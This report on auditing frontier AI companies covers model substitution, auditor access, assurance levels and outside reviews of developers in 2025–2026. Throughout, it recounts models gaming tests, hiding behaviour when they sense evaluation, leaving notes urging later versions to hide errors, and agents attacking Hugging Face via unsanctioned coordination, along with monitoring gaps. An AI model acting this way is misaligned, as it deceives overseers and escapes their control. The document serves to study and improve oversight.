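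A developer can also leave results out of a commitment, such as the scores of worse versions of the model. It could announce in advance which version it will test, much as drug companies register trials, but the auditor would still need outside evidence that the developer had run no earlier tests.

The thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* adds a third party to bring in outside evidence. In its example, a bank commits to the customer records it has authorised for training. The developer separately commits to the data it used, and the auditor learns how far the two sets overlap without seeing either. So far the method works only for linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of statistical model. It also relies on the bank's records being genuine, much as the warhead test relies on the reference warhead being genuine.

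### Whether customers get the model that passed

A company can prove that one model scored well and then sell access to another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this "model substitution" and considers it mainly as a way to save money, such as charging for a model with 405 billion weights while running one with 70 billion. To avoid detection, a company could use a compressed copy of the advertised model, substitute the cheaper model in only some replies, or watch for standard test questions and send those to the advertised model. It could also withhold details that would help an auditor, such as the probability of each word in a reply.

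*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether an outsider can tell from the text of the replies that a company has substituted another model. Its method estimates the share of replies that came from the other model. When all of them did, the average estimate was 0.53, about half the true share, and the method raised an alarm in 78% of trials. When the company had only slightly changed how randomly the model chose its words, the estimate was 0.04 and the method raised an alarm in 8% of trials. But it also raised an alarm in 61% of trials when only the amount of reasoning before each answer had changed. An auditor who treated every alarm as a substitution would accuse some honest companies, though a change in reasoning could also matter for safety.

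Comparisons like this are most useful for checking relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other firms' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) records a fingerprint of each model's typical replies from a reference service and tests whether the relay's replies match it. When an auditor is checking the developer itself, the only reference may be the developer's own service. Marleau and colleagues raised the same problem about warheads.

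A published commitment to the weights can serve as the reference. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge a reply after receiving it, which would require the developer to prove that the committed model can produce it. By the sampling formula, customers would need 299 random challenges to have a 95% chance of catching a developer that uses another model for 1% of its replies. At zkLLM's speed, proving that many replies for a model the size of Llama 2 would take about 32 hours of computing, even if each reply took only one run of the model. The developer would also have to sign its replies, or it could deny having sent the ones it couldn't prove.

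In the enclave system, every reply can come with an attestation that the audited model produced it. For customers who check the attestations, this removes most of the risk that the model they are using differs from the one that was audited. But the attestation has to cover the filters and standing instructions around the model as well as its weights, because a developer can make a product much less safe by changing the filters or instructions.

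### Whether the test measures safety

A company can prove that a test score is correct and still use it to support a false safety claim. Volkswagen could have proved that its cars passed the laboratory emissions test, even though they polluted more on the road. Similarly, an enclave can attest to a model's test results, but the model may have recognised the test and behaved more cautiously than usual.

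The privacy of these methods can make a bad test harder to spot. South and colleagues describe two ways to package a proof. If the developer publishes a proof for every question, outsiders see all the answers and can look for problems that the test's designers didn't consider. They might find, for example, that a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy does much worse on women or on people with dark skin. If the developer proves only the total score, it protects its model better against copying, but outsiders can't find such problems.

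Attestations can help customers challenge a misleading score. In the system Schnabl and colleagues propose, a customer who gets a dangerous answer can show a regulator the signed record linking the question, the answer, the model and its audit result. The developer then can't easily claim that the customer invented the answer or that it came from a different model.

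## What access an auditor of frontier AI needs for each kind of claim

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. AI companies make safety claims about their staff, computers and past as well as their models. A company may say that thieves can't reach its model weights, or that an accident it disclosed was the only one. An auditor with a customer account can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but nothing about how the company stores the weights.

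### Four kinds of access

In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues divide access into black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. With grey-box access, the auditor sees part of what happens inside a model, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, including its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor could hold a full copy of the weights and still not know what the developer trained them on, so the four categories can't all be ranked on a single scale.

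Casper and colleagues also describe a way to give white-box access without handing over the weights. The auditor sends its analysis programs to the developer's computers, which run them and return the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and contributed to their paper, argues in a 2024 note, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that looking inside a model helps explain why it behaves as it does. The AuditBench experiment gives some reason for caution, because white-box tools didn't help its AI agent with the harder models.

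The table covers six common claims. It assumes that the company doesn't falsify the records it supplies.

| Claim | Least access that could test it | What the company still controls | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Black-box access to a version without safeguards, with enough time and computing power | Which checkpoint the auditor gets, and for how long | The auditor couldn't bring out the capability with the effort it made |
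| The model does not tend to deceive | The model's full written reasoning, white-box access and records of real use | Which records of real use the auditor sees | The auditor's methods found no deception in the situations it examined |
| Training did not reward a given behaviour | Training data, scoring code, recorded attempts with their scores, and intermediate checkpoints | Which training runs it hands over | The auditor found no such reward in the runs it searched |
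| The company monitors a stated share of internal use | Server records of all use, and monitoring records to match against them | Whether the server records are complete | The share is about right for the servers on the list |
| The weights are secure | Permission to attack the network from inside, plus access logs and staff interviews | Which systems and methods of attack are in scope | This team couldn't reach the weights in the time it had |
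| There were no other incidents | Raw logs, internal messages and private interviews with staff the auditor chooses | Whether the logs and messages are complete | The auditor found no other incident where it looked |

### A missing capability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails to plan a cyberattack might succeed with a better prompt, more attempts or a set of hacking tools.

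Auditors may underestimate what a model can do if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, because they can't tell whether it is unable to help or only unwilling. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without these safeguards, which is an easy way to remove this cause of underestimates.

The software around a model, which OpenAI calls the harness, also affects the model's performance. It lets the model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes during a long task. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim the setup was designed to support. A weak result in a plain chat window, for example, would be poor evidence about what the same model could do with a good harness.

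These errors matter less when a model falls far short of the dangerous level. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, assessed the model in 2025 and found that it could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 40 minutes. METR judged this well below what the model would need to automate AI research or to spread and survive on its own. Even if better prompting had tripled the figure, it would have been only eight hours. But the comparable figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, was more than ten hours. As models improve, an underestimate of the same size is more likely to change the conclusion.

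Auditors also need enough time to find a capability, since a rushed test can miss it and make the model look safer. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model for biological risks before release, although a voluntary industry standard says that independent evaluations often need at least 20. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the rapidly rising cost of computing power also constrains evaluators.

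### A tendency to deceive

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone pushes it, but claims about deception concern how it behaves without that pressure. Auditors usually test these claims by inventing a situation in which deception would help the model reach a goal. They then have to infer how it would behave in other situations.

This inference is weaker if the model can tell that the situation is a test. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and 20.6% for later experimental models. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studied the problem with OpenAI that year.

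The rise is probably real, but the two percentages don't measure its size well, because the rate depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* reports that in one of Apollo's tests, where the model faced a threat of retraining if it scored too well, Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being evaluated 33% of the time. A model can also recognise a test without writing this down, so all these rates may be too low.

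Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model more often mentioned that it was being tested, which might explain part of the improvement. According to Hobbhahn, models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed this awareness and fewer when they added it.

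Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, to deal with models that can tell when they are being tested. An auditor with this access could look for activity that marks a situation as a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. The auditor can't be sure that it has found all such activity, or that suppressing it has no other effects. A model's written reasoning is easier to use for as long as humans can read it, and O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, wants policymakers to make sure that developers keep it readable.

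Records of real use partly avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to think it is being tested. They also help with the wider problem that results may not carry over to new settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Some test results remain useful despite evaluation awareness, because bad behavior is important evidence even when the model suspects a test.

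When an auditor finds no deception, the value of that result depends on how often its methods detect deception when it is present. Redwood Research argues that AI companies and outside evaluators rely on claims about this detection rate that neither capability tests nor auditing games strongly support. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive, and that its methods detect such tendencies 35% of the time, about the success rate of ordinary chat in AuditBench, with no false alarms. Finding nothing then lowers that chance only to 14%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 2%, but nobody knows the true detection rate for deception that arises by accident in a commercial model.

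### What training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can accidentally reward cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a programming task. In four of them it edits the file that checks its work, and these attempts score 1.0. The other 16 score 0.5 on average. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to edit the file.

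An auditor checking whether a model exploits flaws in its scoring needs the recorded attempts and their scores. It can search for attempts that show this behaviour and compare their scores with those of other attempts at the same task, since easier tasks produce higher scores. It also needs the scoring code, which may contain flaws the model hasn't yet exploited. A search that finds nothing may have missed exploits it wasn't designed to detect. For example, a search for edits to the scoring file would miss a model that worked out which answers would pass and printed them.

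An auditor who can test the finished model still needs these records. Apollo Research notes that tests of the final checkpoint can miss scheming, its term for a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A model might learn to cheat early in training and later learn to hide it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI's published findings, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

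Models can also do damage before they are finished. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. Apollo Research argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that testing before public release was an inadequate way to manage AI's risks. Testing before sale works for cars because the main danger is to customers, but an AI developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before anyone else can.

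Few outsiders have audited a training run. According to *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, developers have little reason to share training records until outsiders know how to assess them, but outsiders can't learn how without the records. The paper proposes that evaluators start with intermediate checkpoints alone and inspect training data later. The early steps would help build trust, but they couldn't test well a claim about whether training rewarded a behaviour, because checkpoints show when the behaviour appeared and an auditor would also need the scores it received during training.

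### Monitoring, security and incidents

A company's claim that it monitors 99% of its staff's AI use depends on two lists, one of every use and one of the uses its monitoring system recorded. If the auditor draws 1,000 uses at random from the server records and finds 990 of them in the monitoring records, the true share for those servers probably lies between 98.2% and 99.5%. But if the company left an unmonitored research cluster out of the server records, and that cluster accounts for 5% of all use, the real share is about 94%.

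Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting as a defence against such omissions, though they describe it as technically difficult. The auditor adds up the computing power that the declared work should have needed and compares the total with what the company's hardware supplied. A large gap could mean undeclared work or bad bookkeeping. Bills from an outside cloud provider would make the accounting more reliable.

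The auditor also has to find out whether the company uses "monitoring" to mean that software saves a record, that another model scans the record for trouble, or that a person reads it. Even a complete system may miss most misbehaviour. To measure how much it misses, auditors can have a model misbehave on purpose and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring.

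To test whether the weights are secure, the auditor needs to try to steal them, starting with the access that an employee or contractor has. It doesn't need access to the model. An attack from outside alone can make a weak network look secure, as it did at Target. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar risk at AI companies, which may protect their public service well but leave weight storage or training systems exposed. They add that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Even if the auditor's attack fails, someone else may have stolen the weights earlier, and the logs may not show it because a skilled intruder may have altered them, as happened at DigiNotar.

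The claim that there were no other incidents is purely about completeness, and it depends on what counts as an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may reject that count. A company using a narrower definition could also honestly deny it, so the auditor should settle the definition before looking at the evidence.

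An auditor given every log still couldn't read them all. Suppose a company has ten million records of internal AI use and 80 contain a serious incident. The auditor would have to read about 370,000 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take one person about six years. Searching for suspicious commands would be much faster, but it would find only what the auditor thought to look for. An AI model could read everything, though AuditBench's agent sometimes had the evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion. If the auditor used the company's own model to read the records, the auditor would also be relying on part of what is being audited.

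Employees can shorten an auditor's search, as Dinesh Thakur did when he told the FDA which of Ranbaxy's records to distrust. They are more likely to help if the auditor chooses whom to interview and the company doesn't attend the interviews.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits on a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access, spends longer on the audit and takes less on trust. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

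| Level | Main access | What it could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of black-box access to several versions, with some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, and problems in areas it didn't sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
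| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs by several independent teams, with short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

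They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the dates for both assume that large investments begin soon. Much of what AAL-4 requires is still being researched, including tools that prove which training runs took place and inspections that destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

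The six claims need different levels of access. A company could support a modest claim about a missing capability with AAL-1 if it said how hard the auditors had tried to find it. Auditors at AAL-2 could check the monitored share on declared servers by sampling logs and comparing computing records. A claim that there were no other incidents arguably needs AAL-3, which gives auditors continuing access to internal messages about safety. AAL-3 isn't available yet, so a company that makes this claim today is asking outsiders to take a substantial part of it on trust.

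The scale is meant for companies as well as individual models, because an auditor may assess one model accurately and still learn little about the company's others. A developer can have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part of a company as if it covered the whole.

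Broader audits are also harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as their scope widens from a model to a system and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a fairly precise answer about one model and a vaguer one about the company.

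### The case for employee-level access

An auditor that requests specific documents can get only those it knows to ask for. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires embedded assessors with access equivalent to an employee's. An employee can browse source code, notice a worried discussion and ask a colleague about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help auditors find their blind spots. She also wants assessors to be able to read internal messages.

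In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and any limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also proposed investigating incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI has since agreed to an assessment in which METR can set its own priorities within one large training run and sample the run's checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records. This is close to the access an auditor would need to test a claim about what that run rewarded.

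Deep access helps most with claims about training and incidents. It helps much less with testing for a dangerous capability, where an auditor would probably gain more from a version of the model without safeguards and another month of work than from working in the company's office.

### Why companies resist

The records most useful to an auditor are often the ones a company most wants to keep secret. Its scoring methods and training data may explain both why a model cheats and why it is better than a rival's. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. An auditor could also leak secrets by accident, because they can't forget how one developer solved a problem when they advise the next.

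Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs best, but argues that outside specialists could build up expertise in scheming by working across several companies, and publish only their conclusions. This would give one small organisation access to several rivals' secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted that risk on a limited scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single study in which METR used the four companies' most capable internal models.

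Security is a stronger objection than commercial secrecy, because outsiders would suffer too if someone stole a dangerous model. Each account with access to the weights is another that an attacker could compromise. But an auditor can check most of the claims in the table without holding the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for remote evaluations with more than black-box access. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company laptops, on-site work and "clean teams", whose members may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

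Some of these safeguards let the company watch the auditor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also have secrets, especially test questions they want to reuse, which a developer could learn from a monitored laptop. Secure enclaves could protect both sides, but Brundage and colleagues report that one such system, tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, had so far run only on small models outside commercial use.

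The Frontier Model Forum makes a broader case for the companies, saying that outside assessments can help build confidence in safety claims but are not the only way, and that they complement a developer's internal work without replacing it. Internal teams know their systems well, and few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments. Repeating every test would also take a great deal of time and computing power. These are good reasons to let internal teams do most of the testing, but internal testing doesn't help much if the company is hiding something, because the teams report to the people who would be hiding it.

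Few people at a large developer can see everything, so a company that grants an auditor employee-level access must still decide which employees' access to match. Reuters reports that Anthropic gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. If a model deceived only customers, an auditor without customer data might have to learn of it from the company.

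## What outside audits of AI companies did and reported in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, outside testers usually got access to a frontier AI model shortly before its release and reported how it behaved. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes one such test, which lasted three weeks. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1–2% of attempts. In one timed task, o3 replaced the functions that measure running time, which made its program seem to finish very quickly.

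Since then, companies have also let outsiders question their written safety arguments, test unreleased models and, in a few cases, work in their offices. METR has done much of this work. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), its own assessment of the models it had deployed by that summer. The report estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act against human intentions and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

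Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR checked it. Anthropic sent a draft on 11 February, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. METR read the whole report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. Its reviewers asked Anthropic's staff about more than two dozen points, using comments on the document and a shared Slack channel. METR also used its own tests of Opus 4.6, but for most of the argument it relied on evidence Anthropic selected.

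Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared, as they can with a registered drug trial. In the end, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

METR assessed 15 of Anthropic's claims and agreed or mostly agreed with 14, including the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind eight of the 15. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 would very probably be unable to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of some less serious bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests hadn't caught. For example, while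 measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it looked for cheating differently in each case.

Some of what METR learned privately made it trust Anthropic's evidence less. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated this ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to think other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

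METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10%. If the monitored 10% is a random sample of sessions, a single act of sabotage has a 90% chance of going unmonitored, and seven acts in separate sessions have a 48% chance of all going unmonitored.

Anthropic revised its report after these exchanges, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from a second version of its review. METR still said it would have been less confident in the main conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't edit that evidence, but public use is better at ruling out obvious disasters than subtle sabotage, which users might not notice.

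### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet automate AI research. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

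In its first review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, but worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It learned more while reviewing a different Anthropic report between 6 March and 27 April. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, a mistake that a reviewer with only the published figures could not have found.

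The survey had other faults. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have looked unanimously reassuring. Anthropic also followed up only with the people who gave alarming answers, which can correct false alarms but can't identify employees who were too optimistic about safety. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

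METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report didn't establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone. It based its conclusion largely on its tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic again had a right to veto the review, but this time it made no redactions.

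In its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of that report.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, whereas a review of one company's report can't show whether its rivals run the same risks. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' full written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could test the models itself, but it had fewer ways to check the companies' accounts of their own monitoring.

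METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published its findings on 19 May. It designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a model.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, reports a finding that a rogue AI agent could not yet withstand an active investigation. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) The rogue agent couldn't fake many kinds of logs without making errors, or adapt to a systematic shutdown once discovered. This is reassuring only if someone starts an investigation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably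 responsible.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved during the attack. According to the magazine Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data they received had limitations, for a total of six days.

METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to find out how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

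The three researchers had at most 18 days on site between them, too few to read all 70,000 items themselves. At one item a minute, that would take one person about 146 eight-hour days. They left much of the reading to AI agents, and warned in their report that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

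These problems affect some findings more than others. Another team could confirm the number of messages fairly easily by recounting them in the same logs. The agents' motive is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the messages and reasoning they chose to examine, partly with AI tools that missed things. The investigation covered only one incident, so it gives little indication of whether there were others.

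### A pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which examined the claim that OpenAI's monitoring would catch its agents if they misbehaved. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

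METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes. They assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The monitoring may well be better now, but the only evidence outsiders have of that is OpenAI's own statements.

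OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't tell how much it removed. The two groups said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

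METR had much longer to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on its training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an estimate based on benchmark scores of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

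METR estimated a greater acceleration than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's published documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could have suggested a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but he thinks that explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

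In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. It had been equally sceptical of the earlier survey of 16 employees, whose answers pointed towards low risk. This consistency is a modest sign that METR wasn't choosing evidence to suit a conclusion.

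However, Anthropic supplied the data, and the benchmark figure uses its own version of a public index of AI capabilities. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress probably won't deter investors, though it may worry governments.

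Readers can't weigh most of this evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, according to a METR statement reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR accepted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. This matters more because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

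Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but outsiders can't judge whether it covers everything Anthropic removed.

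Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic had moved first, giving METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. McCandlish says the acceleration report began well before the pledge and is separate from it, so that report isn't evidence of how Anthropic is keeping its promise.

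On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on the assessors' own accounts.

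| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees they can speak to, and can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any its monitors missed | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
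| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating; six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a further test of its monitoring.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim covers all internal use. In the first stage, Apollo will see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but it will also need records of unflagged use to find attempts that the monitors missed.

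Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood had no comparable right to disclose redactions.

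Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims, and an attestation is a statement OpenAI can be held to. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. But to request an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI might then guess who said it.

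The terms also make it harder for an employee to raise a concern privately. NPR reports that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That might well deter an employee who wanted to tell the assessors which records to distrust, as Dinesh Thakur told the FDA about Ranbaxy.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is also open about its limits. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. It will also review selected tests and many transcripts from past training and testing runs. It can ask for more, and will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It isn't taking payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

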